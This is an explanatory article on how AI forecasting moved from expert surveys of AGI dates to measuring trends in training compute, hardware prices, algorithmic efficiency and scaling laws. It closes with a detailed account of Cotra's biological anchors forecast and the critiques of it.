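# How AI forecasting moved from predicting AGI dates to measuring compute, data and algorithms

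## Two ways to forecast AI: asking for dates and measuring inputs

AI forecasters estimate how fast artificial intelligence will improve and when it will reach given levels of ability. They have two main methods. They ask informed people for dates, or they measure what developers use to build AI systems, such as computing power and data, and study how those quantities grow. Since about 2020, specialist forecasters have shifted much of their effort from dates to measurement, though they still produce dates.

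Most of the dates are for the arrival of either artificial general intelligence (AGI) or transformative AI. AGI is AI that can do roughly all the cognitive work people can do. Transformative AI is AI that affects society as much as the industrial revolution did. It is defined by its effect rather than its abilities, so it need not arrive at the same time as AGI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) points out that an AI system might transform the economy without being general. A timeline estimate is a date, or a probability distribution over dates, for the arrival of AGI or transformative AI.

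A forecast date for AGI means little unless the reader knows which definition was used, because definitions vary and a stricter one should give a later date. The survey in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) required machines to beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* required AI to be better than humans at every cognitive task, which leaves out physical work such as wiring a house. The median forecast in that exercise was 2030.

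Governments want timeline estimates because laws and infrastructure take years to change. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of self-driving vehicles, which might replace millions of driving jobs within a decade and would require new infrastructure, new laws and protection against hackers. Timelines also matter to people deciding where to direct their careers or donations. In the podcast interview *Jaime Sevilla on Trends in Machine Learning*, the Hear This Idea hosts said that the case for working to prevent AI catastrophes rests partly on whether transformative AI is likely within our lifetimes.

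### Asking researchers for dates

Direct estimation means estimating a timeline from expert opinion or overall judgement, without a model of measured quantities. The best-known examples are three surveys led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, in 2016, 2022 and 2023. She and her colleagues invited researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences and asked nearly the same questions each time.

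The main question concerned "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to consider whether this was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a probability curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the averaged curve reached 50%. This year is the midpoint of the averaged distribution, not the middle respondent's answer, though news reports often call it the experts' median.

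A smaller group of respondents instead got a question about the "full automation of labor", the point when machines could carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Survey | People who responded | 50% chance: every task | 50% chance: every job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The two columns differ by 75 years in the first survey, 104 in the second and 69 in the third. Yet the questions are nearly equivalent. A job is made up of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job.

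Grace and colleagues do not know why the difference in wording produced a gap longer than most people's working lives. They note that only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about jobs came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and thinking about particular occupations may have made people more cautious. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the 2023 results, adds that some respondents may have pictured the actual adoption of AI, despite being told not to.

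The format of the question also had a large effect. Half of the respondents received fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and supplied the years, while the other half received fixed years and supplied the probabilities. A person with a settled view should give the same probability curve either way. In 2023, the date by which machines had an even chance of outperforming people at every task was 17 years away when respondents supplied the years and 34 years away when they supplied the probabilities. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so the researchers weighted them equally to produce the published date of 2047. Forecasts also varied with where respondents had studied. In 2016, those who had taken their first degree in Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task in 30 years, while those who had taken it in North America expected this in 74.

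The dates also moved unevenly between surveys. The date for every task came forward by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in the roughly 14 months before the 2023 survey. Over the same two periods, the date for every job moved 28 years later and then 48 years earlier. The 2023 survey covered six publication venues instead of two, but respondents from the original two held much the same views as the rest, so the wider sample does not explain the shift. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and respondents may well have been reacting to them. The survey data cannot show whether they were, because respondents gave dates without their reasoning.

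Forecasts that give only a date for AGI are hard to correct, largely because they contain no intermediate quantity to check against observations and no component that a critic can replace with a better figure. If someone gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2047, nothing that happens in 2030 short of AGI itself would prove them wrong, and even its absence in 2048 would be weak evidence against the forecast.

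In 2017, Grace and colleagues saw shorter-term forecasts as a partial remedy, because these could be checked soon enough to show how reliable the experts were. Their survey had also asked about 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry, and respondents expected 20 of them within ten years.

Forecasts of this kind get corrected quickly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarter's set of problems.

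However, a good short-range record does not show whose long-range date to trust, because people can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about AGI. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, reviewed a set of forecasts for 2025 and compared people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with people who expected it later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

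Researchers still ask people for dates, often with questions that are easier to check. In a 2026 survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert answered 2030, the median superforecaster (someone with a strong forecasting record) answered 2028, and the median member of the public answered 2037.

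### Measuring the inputs

The 2017 paper also contained an argument for forecasting from measured trends. A long-running study of political forecasting had found that experts were less accurate than crude statistical extrapolation. Individual breakthroughs in technology are hard to foresee, but long-run progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy has been remarkably regular. If the inputs to AI follow similarly regular trends, a forecaster can start from those.

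An input is anything used to produce an AI system. Four matter most here:

- Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers.
- Hardware price-performance is the computation per second that a dollar of hardware buys.
- The data stock is the amount of usable training data in existence. For text, researchers usually count it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
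- Algorithmic efficiency describes how little training compute a model needs to reach a fixed level of performance. It improves when researchers find better model designs and training methods.

In a 2024 interview, AXRP's *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, the director of Epoch AI said that training compute for notable models was growing about fourfold a year. He said the compute needed for a fixed level of performance in language models was falling about threefold a year, and hardware was improving by about 35% a year. Researchers have to estimate some of the training compute because developers often do not publish it.

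The gains in compute and in algorithms multiply. If a developer uses four times as much compute as a year earlier, and each operation achieves three times as much, the result is equivalent to using 12 times the compute at the old efficiency. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. Two years at these rates would multiply it by 144.

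Training compute already reflects hardware and data, so they are not counted as further multipliers. Better hardware accounts for a factor of 1.35 in the fourfold growth of training compute, which leaves a factor of roughly three. Sevilla attributed most of that to greater spending, with smaller contributions from longer training runs and less precise number formats. Training on more data also increases compute, because each extra token takes computation to process. However many chips a developer buys, the stock of existing text limits how much data it can train on.

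Forecasters often quote a doubling time instead of a yearly growth rate. If a quantity grows by a factor of g each year, then after t months it has grown by g^(t/12). Setting this equal to 2 and solving for t gives

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm. For training compute, g = 4, so the doubling time is 12 × 0.693 / 1.386, or 6 months. For growth given as a percentage, g includes the starting amount, so 35% a year means g = 1.35 and not 0.35.

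Grace's team had also asked about inputs, though the answers were opinions rather than measurements. Respondents estimated how much less AI progress there would have been in the previous decade with half as much of each input. On average, they thought a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have reduced progress most, and halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress would have reduced it least. Answers varied widely for every input, and so many people answered "0%" or "100%" that Grace and colleagues suspected these respondents had misunderstood the question.

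### Scaling laws

Measuring inputs is of little use to forecasters unless they know how much increasing those inputs would improve AI. Part of that knowledge comes from scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's loss from its size, data and training compute.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is lower when the model gave a higher probability to the token that came next. Researchers average the loss over a large body of text. A model's size is its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

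Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models ranging from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion. They found that loss fell along a smooth curve as they increased size, data or compute, provided that neither of the others was holding the model back. For size the formula is

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and N_c a fitted constant. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95. The exponent for compute, when spent in the best way, is about 0.05, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by roughly 11%. Large increases in input buy small and steady reductions in loss.

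The same paper approximates training compute as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, training uses about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust that parameter.

A developer with a fixed compute budget therefore has to choose between a larger model and more data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, studied this choice by training over 400 models, and fitted the formula

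L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is not perfectly predictable. The term A / N^α is the penalty for limited model size, and B / D^β is the penalty for limited training data. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the results. Enlarging the model reduces only the size penalty, so after a point the developer gains more by adding data.

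The two papers gave different advice on how to use ten times as much compute. Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model 5.5 times larger, trained on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both equally, by about 3.2 times. They attributed much of the disagreement to the schedule for the learning rate, which controls how far each training step adjusts the parameters. Kaplan's team had used one schedule for all its models, which made training on less data look worse than it was.

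Hoffmann's team tested their advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Gopher, an earlier model trained with the same amount of compute, had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a large range of tasks and scored more than seven percentage points higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that it is the best choice only for minimising training loss at a fixed training budget. Developers who expect heavy use often train a smaller model on far more data, because it is cheaper to run. A replication attempt, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), also challenged Hoffmann's estimates of the formula's constants and their confidence intervals. Forecasters have better reason to rely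 on the curve's general shape than on its exact numbers.

Loss also doesn't directly measure what most people want to know. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that as models grow, overall loss can follow a smooth curve while performance on individual tasks may improve, level off or get worse. Instead of relying on loss alone, their method learns from past patterns of accuracy. It predicted results on 66 tasks with an average error of 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard formula.

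Predicting a date for AGI from loss requires a further assumption about how much training would be enough, and models with different assumptions disagree widely. A 2023 review by Epoch AI found that one model's median date was 2052 and another's was after 2100.

Neither formula has a term for wages, regulation or firms' willingness to adopt AI, so no value of L can show when AI will change society. Direct measurements of ability do not settle this either, because people disagree about what they imply. Some expect that AI able to automate AI research would transform the economy, and others doubt that the effects would be so dramatic. Because of this disagreement, METR (2025), an organisation that tests what AI models can do, worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey of 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters.

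## Before 2020: the first measurements of computing and algorithmic progress

Forecasters were using computing power to predict human-level AI long before 2020. The roboticist Hans Moravec began thinking this way in the early 1970s, when he found that a mainframe was far too slow for even simple stereoscopic vision in real time. This put him at odds with most of the field, he recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). His adviser, John McCarthy, held that existing computers were fast enough and that AI needed theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins".

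Moravec estimated how much computation the brain does, then extrapolated hardware trends to find when a cheap machine would match it. He compared motion and edge detectors in the human retina with computer vision programs that did similar work, and in *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998) he put the retina at 1 billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, which gave 100 trillion (10^14) instructions per second. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he expected cheap machines to reach that level in the 2020s.

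The inventor Ray Kurzweil used the same approach with a figure for the brain roughly a hundred times Moravec's. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he assumed 10^16 calculations per second and projected that $1,000 would buy this much computing around 2023. The higher figure made little difference to the forecast if computer speed per dollar was doubling every year, as Kurzweil wrote in Scientific American's *The Merging of Mind and Machine*, because a hundredfold gain would then take less than seven years.

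These dates were only for hardware, and Kurzweil conceded in Edge's *The Singularity* that it was "more controversial" whether the software would exist. In a 1998 exchange with Moravec, the economist Robin Hanson asked whether AI progress depended on the typical researcher's computer or on the largest one available to any researcher. Kurzweil's curve could not be used to answer this because it tracked the price of computing in general, not the amount used for AI systems.

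### Algorithmic progress in six fields

AI progress also depends on better algorithms, which Katja Grace tried to measure some years before her surveys of AI researchers. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, she looked at the history of algorithms for clues about how quickly AI might improve after it reached human level, not about when AGI would arrive.

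Grace collected competition results, ratings and published records rather than running experiments. Where computers had also become faster, she estimated how much of the improvement came from hardware and credited the rest to software. In chess, for example, she estimated how many rating points programs gained from a doubling of hardware speed.

| Field | What Grace found |
|---|---|
| Boolean satisfiability (finding values that make a logical formula true) | Solvers improved by 5–15% a year in competitions |
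| Games | Chess programs gained about 50 Elo rating points a year and Go programs about one stone; hardware accounted for around half |
| Factoring | The largest number factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year; hardware's share was unclear |
| Physics simulation | Hardware accounted for roughly half of the improvement |
| Mixed integer programming (a type of optimisation problem) | Some algorithms doubled in speed each year on the same hardware |
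| Machine learning | Gains in percentage accuracy diminished steeply, though some vision tasks had recently sped up |

Overall, algorithms had contributed 50–100% as much as hardware. Grace advised readers to treat many of the estimates as optimistic, because people tend to write about problems on which progress has been fast. Her satisfiability data support the warning, since studies that chose their test problems afterwards showed much faster progress than the competitions did.

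The machine learning results were the least useful for forecasting AI. Accuracy at parsing, or working out the grammar of a sentence, went from 90% in 1992 to 93.2% in 2008. That is a slow rise in accuracy, but it cut errors by about a third, and Grace noted that progress that slows on one measure always accelerates on some other. Percentages also don't show how much computation a better method saves, so a forecaster could not combine them with hardware trends.

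Most of the data also came from before the boom in deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. Grace did quote a 2013 email in which the researcher Yann LeCun described a "smashing victory" by Geoffrey Hinton's team in a contest to classify photographs from the ImageNet collection. Their system, AlexNet, had an error rate of 15%, compared with 25% for others. AI Impacts later noted alongside the findings that machine learning had since progressed faster.

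### Checking the price of computing

AI Impacts also examined the assumption behind Moravec's and Kurzweil's dates, that computing would keep getting cheaper at its usual rate. Its *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compared four long-run series and concluded that computing power per dollar had grown tenfold about every four years over the previous 25 years. The agreement between the series is weaker evidence than it looks, because two of them drew on Moravec's own data and another was a Wikipedia table that AI Impacts called "dubious".

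Two years later, Grace (2017) tried to establish how the price of computing had changed recently and found that the available figures conflicted. Errors of a factor of a thousand matter little on a chart covering ten or fifteen orders of magnitude, but they would hide a change of pace over a few years. Her two best sources were the theoretical performance of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips widely used to train neural networks, and a set of benchmark results. In both, the price of computing was now falling at a rate of about tenfold every 12 years.

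A slowdown like this pushes hardware-based dates much later. A thousandfold fall in price takes 12 years at the old rate and 36 at the new one. Moravec's and Kurzweil's estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of a hundred, which shifts the date by under seven years on Kurzweil's curve but by 24 years at the new rate.

However, the rate depends on which operations one counts. AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) estimated that a tenfold fall in price would take 17 years for standard single-precision arithmetic and 10 years for half-precision, which uses shorter numbers. The estimate was 5 years for half-precision operations that combine a multiplication with an addition. Neural networks consist largely of multiplications and additions and can often use shorter numbers, so the single-precision figure probably understated how fast computing was getting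 cheaper for AI.

### OpenAI's measurement of training compute

In OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez measured how much computation developers actually used to train individual models, whereas prices show only how much a developer could buy with a given budget. They thought training computation was the number most likely to track how powerful the best models were. Their chart covered 15 systems, from AlexNet in 2012 to DeepMind's game-playing programs AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero in 2017.

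They had two ways to estimate training compute. If a paper described the model in enough detail, they counted the operations:

training compute = operations per example × number of examples × passes through the data

Otherwise they worked from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × training time × share of peak speed achieved

When estimating training compute from GPU time, Amodei and Hernandez usually assumed that GPUs achieved a third of their peak speed. AlexNet's developers had published enough detail to estimate its compute both this way and by counting operations. Counting operations means multiplying 1.2 million images by 90 passes and by about 4.5 billion operations per image. The GPU-time estimate uses two GPUs running for five and a half days. Both methods give roughly 5 × 10^17 FLOP. Amodei and Hernandez aimed to be right within a factor of two or three,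 which is accurate enough for a trend this steep.

"AI and Compute" (OpenAI, 2018) found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012 and had grown more than 300,000-fold. Moore's law, taken as a doubling every two years, would have produced a sevenfold increase. Better chips explained part of the growth, but most came from researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them.

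This surprised people who had been thinking about AI in terms of Moore's law. *On AI and Compute* says that the analysis "blew me away" and had at first seemed to be evidence that powerful AI was closer than people thought. OpenAI's chief technology officer, Greg Brockman, used the trend to argue that "near-term AGI" was plausible. OpenAI later added systems going back to 1959, which made the break look sharper because compute had doubled only about every two years until 2012.

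Amodei and Hernandez used a small sample of fifteen systems, and they had picked well-known ones that used a lot of compute for their time. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) used more than 120 systems and estimated that the doubling time was closer to six months.

### Disputes over what the trend meant

Two researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute soon questioned whether the trend pointed to AGI. In *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018), Ryan Carey argued that developers would run out of money. He used the doubling time of 3.5 months that, as AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* records, OpenAI had first published. His argument went as follows:

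- The compute used in the largest experiments grows tenfold about every year.
- On AI Impacts' figures, the price of computation falls tenfold only every 4 to 12 years.
- The cost of the largest experiment therefore rises tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.
- AlphaGo Zero cost about $10 million. If the US government spent 1% of GDP on one experiment, as it once did on the Manhattan Project, it could afford $200 billion.
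- That is 20,000 times as much, and the trend would get there in five to six years. A company able to spend $20 billion would reach its limit in about four.

(Carey made a small error combining the two rates. The correct range is 1.05 to 1.3 years, which brings the limits forward by a few months.) He allowed another three to four years if specialised chips made computing a thousand times cheaper. His overall limit was 3.5 to 10 years, and he stressed that the trend might stop sooner.

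Carey also asked how far the trend would get before the money ran out, using reasoning similar to Moravec's. AI Impacts had collected estimates of the computation needed to simulate a brain, with a median of 10^18 FLOP per second. Eighteen years at that rate comes to about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which the trend would reach within 3.5 years. Carey thought an AI with that much computation might match an adult human if its learning algorithm were as efficient as a person's.

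The weak point is the estimate of the brain's computing speed, which ranged from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 FLOP per second. At the low end, AlphaGo Zero, which could only play Go, had already used more computation than a brain does during childhood. At the high end, the trend would end long before reaching the threshold.

Ben Garfinkel thought the data could just as easily be evidence against AGI arriving soon. In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, which he revised in 2019, he argued that if AI progress had taken far more compute than people realised, each unit of compute had achieved less than they realised. Such fast growth in compute was also harder to sustain, so progress should slow fairly soon, with AI less advanced at that point than people had expected. He compared this to drug research, where people treat it as a problem when spending rises rapidly but new drugs arrive no faster.

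Garfinkel accepted that the conclusion would change if some threshold of compute, such as the brain's, were nearly enough for AGI, because the trend would bring that threshold closer. But he doubted that anyone could convincingly defend every step of that argument. He also pointed out that OpenAI's data covered only the best-funded projects, and would imply little if progress depended on the compute a typical researcher could use. Hanson had raised much the same issue with Moravec 20 years earlier.

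Garfinkel's objection was sound when he made it. Amodei and Hernandez had said only that more compute seemed to lead predictably to better performance in many areas, and Kaplan and colleagues did not publish their scaling laws until 2020.

### Measuring algorithms in FLOP

Hernandez then turned to algorithms with his OpenAI colleague Tom Brown. Grace's machine learning figures had been in percentages, which do not convert into compute. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, avoided this by holding performance constant and measuring how much compute it took to get there:

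1. They fixed the target at AlexNet's performance on ImageNet. For 79.1% of images, the right label was among AlexNet's five best guesses.
2. They took later image classifiers, mostly from public code, and trained each from scratch until it matched AlexNet.
3. They multiplied the FLOP needed per image by the number of images and by the number of passes through the data.
4. They compared the totals and picked out each model that had set a new record for efficiency.

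EfficientNet-b0, released in 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet because it made 22 times fewer passes through the data and used half as much compute per pass. The compute required had halved about every 16 months over the seven years between the two models. Moore's law would have cut the cost by a factor of 11 over the same period.

Since both improvements were now in the same units, Hernandez and Brown could multiply them. By 2018, training compute had grown 300,000-fold and algorithms had become 25 times more efficient, so effective compute had grown 7.5 million-fold. They called this part of the paper more speculative than the rest.

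The 16-month figure is based on six record-setting models, including AlexNet, and a single image task. With so few data points, small choices about method can greatly affect the result. AlexNet came within half a percentage point of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. Stopping there would have reduced the measured gain from 44-fold to 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also made the learning rate fall more smoothly during training of the later models, which often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four.

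Compute requirements for a higher level of accuracy on ImageNet halved every 17 months, close to the 16-month rate, but they fell faster in translation. A newer design called the Transformer matched a translation system from three years earlier, using 61 times less compute, which amounts to a halving every six months. Over ten years, training becomes about 180 times more efficient with a 16-month halving time and about a million times more efficient with a six-month one.

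The method also misses new capabilities, because researchers can only measure savings on something AI can already do. The 44-fold figure does not include AlexNet's own advance, which was to reach an accuracy that no earlier system had achieved. Hernandez and Brown suggested that scaling up DQN, a 2013 system that learned to play video games, to AlphaGo's level at Go might easily have taken 1,000 times more compute than AlphaGo used. They concluded that their figure probably understated overall algorithmic progress. In OpenAI's summary of the work, they declined to predict whether the trend would continue.

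Forecasters had little other evidence on algorithmic progress. Ajeya Cotra used the paper as her main source on the subject for a 2020 timeline forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* later argued that AlexNet's accuracy had been too easy a target to show how fast algorithms were improving at the frontier.

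## 2020: a timeline forecast built on training compute

In September 2020, Ajeya Cotra posted a draft report that used training compute to forecast when transformative AI might arrive. She was a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the foundation had asked her when human-level AI would arrive. Cotra answered the narrower question of when a developer might be able to afford the computation needed to train a "transformative model". She defined this as a single AI model that would amount to transformative AI once many copies of it were running.

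Moravec and Kurzweil had asked when a cheap computer would match the brain's speed. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Cotra instead estimated how much computation it would take to train something like a brain, and converted expected improvements in algorithms into the same units. Anyone who disagreed with her date could now dispute a particular number and propose a better one.

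The full report was more than 200 pages long with its appendices, and came with a model written in Python. When Cotra released the report in the post *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020), she warned that the estimates were still changing and asked readers not to share the main graphs on social media without their context.

### How the calculation works

Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* divides the forecast into two parts, the compute a transformative model would need and the compute a developer could afford. The steps are:

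1. Estimate how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020. Since nobody knows, this estimate is a probability distribution.
2. Reduce the requirement for each later year, because algorithms improve.
3. Estimate how much computation a dollar will buy in each year.
4. Estimate how much a developer will be willing to spend on one training run in each year.
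5. Multiply the results of steps 3 and 4 to get the affordable compute, and find the probability that it is enough.

Cotra treated compute as the main bottleneck. Many deep learning methods were decades old and became competitive only when researchers had enough compute to use them. Scaling laws also suggested that more compute would keep producing better models. Compute is also easier to measure than data or algorithms.

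Training one giant model is a crude way to build transformative AI, and developers might find a cheaper way. Epoch AI therefore describes the answer to Cotra's question as a "soft upper bound" on when transformative AI will arrive.

### The biological anchors

Step 1 is the hard part. Cotra used the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into "training" it. That question has no single answer, so she used six estimates, which she called biological anchors. For comparison, OpenAI's language model GPT-3, released shortly before she finished most of the work, took about 10^23 FLOP to train.

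| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | As much computation as a brain does from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized model that learns from tasks of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | A model with brain-like speed and as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | A brain-sized model that learns from tasks of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
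| Neural network, long horizon | A brain-sized model that learns from tasks of 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | As much computation as all nervous systems have done since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The weights add up to 90% because Cotra reserved the other 10% for the possibility that all six anchors were far too low. Each median comes from a wide distribution.

**Human lifetime.** This estimate multiplied the brain's computing speed by about a billion seconds, the time it takes a person to reach age 32. Cotra considered the result far too low and raised it. Her reasons included that the things people build tend to be less efficient than their counterparts in nature, and that the unadjusted figure implied a substantial chance that AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft II, had already used enough compute for a transformative model.

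Cotra estimated the computation done over the course of evolution at 10^41 FLOP. She assumed that about 10^21 of our ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one did as much computation as a nematode, a tiny worm. Over 500 million years, the total works out to roughly 6,000 FLOP per second for each animal. One critic argued that it was too low, perhaps by many orders of magnitude, because it covered only the animals' neurons, and repeating evolution on a computer would also mean simulating the world they lived in.

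The three neural network anchors carry 65% of the weight. Holden Karnofsky explains in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021) that Cotra assumed a model about ten times the size of a human brain, in case artificial networks are less efficient. Size here means computation per "subjective second", the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. For a language model, that much data is three or four words. Cotra estimated the model's parameter count from the usual ratio of parameters to computation in existing networks, then used scaling laws to estimate how many data points it would need.

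The three anchors differ in their effective horizon length, which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. This takes almost no time when the task is predicting the next word, but it might take months when the task is running a research project. Horizon length matters because training requires so many attempts. A million attempts at a one-second task take 12 days of experience, while a million at a one-hour task take 114 years.

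Cotra considered the horizon length her largest source of uncertainty, and the report's technical reviewers disputed it more than any other part. Many long tasks can be split into short ones. Karnofsky points out that a model that has learned to write a good next sentence might produce a whole essay by repeating that step, without being trained on whole essays. If scientific research can be split the same way, the long-horizon anchor is far too high.

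**Genome.** The human genome contains less than a billion bytes, while GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters. A model with only as many parameters as the genome has bytes would need much less data. But training it would resemble evolution, in which feedback on a change to the genome is slow and sparse, so Cotra considered only long horizons for this anchor. She also raised the estimate because existing AI models looked little like a genome.

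### Algorithms, prices and spending

Cotra expected the price of computation to halve about every two and a half years until it had fallen a millionfold. She expected spending on the largest training runs to rise quickly until 2025 and then double every two years. Like Carey, she capped spending on a single run at 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy.

She assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years, up to a maximum total reduction that depended on the anchor. She had studied this part of the forecast least. "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends," she wrote, as quoted in Astral Codex Ten.

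She started from Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time. For Grace's 2013 study, she relied on a colleague's impression that the results fitted halving times of 13 to 36 months. She did not examine the study in detail because most of it predated deep learning.

Cotra then chose a slower rate than Hernandez and Brown had measured, for two reasons:

- Large groups of researchers had worked directly on narrow problems with clear benchmarks, such as ImageNet. Nobody could work directly on making a transformative model cheaper to train, because nobody had trained one.
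- A transformative model might require progress on several partly separate problems, such as vision, language and motor control.

She acknowledged "massive room for judgment" in this adjustment and expected some readers to adjust in the other direction. The choice has a large effect over a long forecast. Over 30 years, a halving time of two and a half years cuts the compute needed for training by a factor of about 4,000, while a halving time of 16 months cuts it by a factor of about 6 million. Later measurements found much faster progress than she had assumed.

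### A worked example

The medium-horizon anchor has the largest weight. A simplified version of the calculation for it goes as follows:

1. **Requirement.** Cotra took the brain's speed from work by Joe Carlsmith, whose central figure was about 10^15 FLOP per second. A model ten times as large does 10^16 FLOP per subjective second. The middle of the horizon range, on a logarithmic scale, is about 32,000 seconds, and the report's median estimate of the data needed was 22 trillion data points. Multiplying the three gives 7 × 10^33 FLOP. Cotra's full distribution has a median of 3 × 10^34, which the remaining steps use.
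2. **Gap.** This is 3 × 10^11 times GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP. Closing the gap takes about 38 doublings.
3. **Cost in 2020.** Cotra estimated that a dollar bought 10^17 FLOP. GPT-3's compute would then have cost about $1 million, and the transformative model's would have cost $300,000 trillion, thousands of times the world's annual output.
4. **Speed of progress.** Algorithms and prices each contribute 0.4 doublings a year, and spending contributes 0.5. The total is 1.3 doublings a year, or growth of about 2.5 times.
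5. **Date.** Dividing 38 by 1.3 gives 29 years, so the developer can afford the model in 2049. The training run would then cost about $26 billion, well below the spending ceiling.

This version leaves out the rapid increase in spending that Cotra expected before 2025, which would bring the date forward.

At 1.3 doublings a year, a tenfold change in the compute requirement moves the date by only about two and a half years. The same calculation gives 2033 for the lifetime anchor and 2056 for the long-horizon anchor, even though the second requires a billion times as much compute. The date is more sensitive to the growth rates. If algorithms had kept improving at Hernandez and Brown's pace, the medium-horizon date would be 2043 instead of 2049.

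Cotra's full model repeated this comparison for every year up to 2100, using the whole range of possible requirements. It gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

She thought the model's probabilities were too high for the near future, because unforeseen obstacles such as regulation could cause delays. For the distant future she thought they were too low, since researchers would probably have found other ways to build transformative AI by then.

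### Whether brains and evolution can constrain the date

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the whole approach in December 2021. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) is an imagined dialogue that begins in 1988, when Moravec predicts strong AI around 2010. Yudkowsky argued that people can sometimes foresee that a technology will eventually arrive, but almost never predict its timing correctly until it is about two years away.

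Yudkowsky's main objection was that the compute needed for a task depends on the algorithm, and an AI system would not use the brain's. Knowing how much computation the brain does therefore reveals little about how much an AI system would need. The evolution anchor has the same problem. *Moore's Law*, a wiki page that collects passages by Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten, summarises his point that scientists in a laboratory and nematodes eating one another are such different ways of designing something that the amount of computation one requires is no guide to the amount the other requires.

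Yudkowsky also expected new methods to make the calculation irrelevant. Nobody could build an aeroplane at any price in 1900, but people could by 1920, and a forecast that assumed a steady rate of improvement would have missed that change. If existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers had decades to find better ones. He therefore thought Cotra's dates were probably too late, though he kept this opinion separate from his claim that biological estimates provide very little information about timing.

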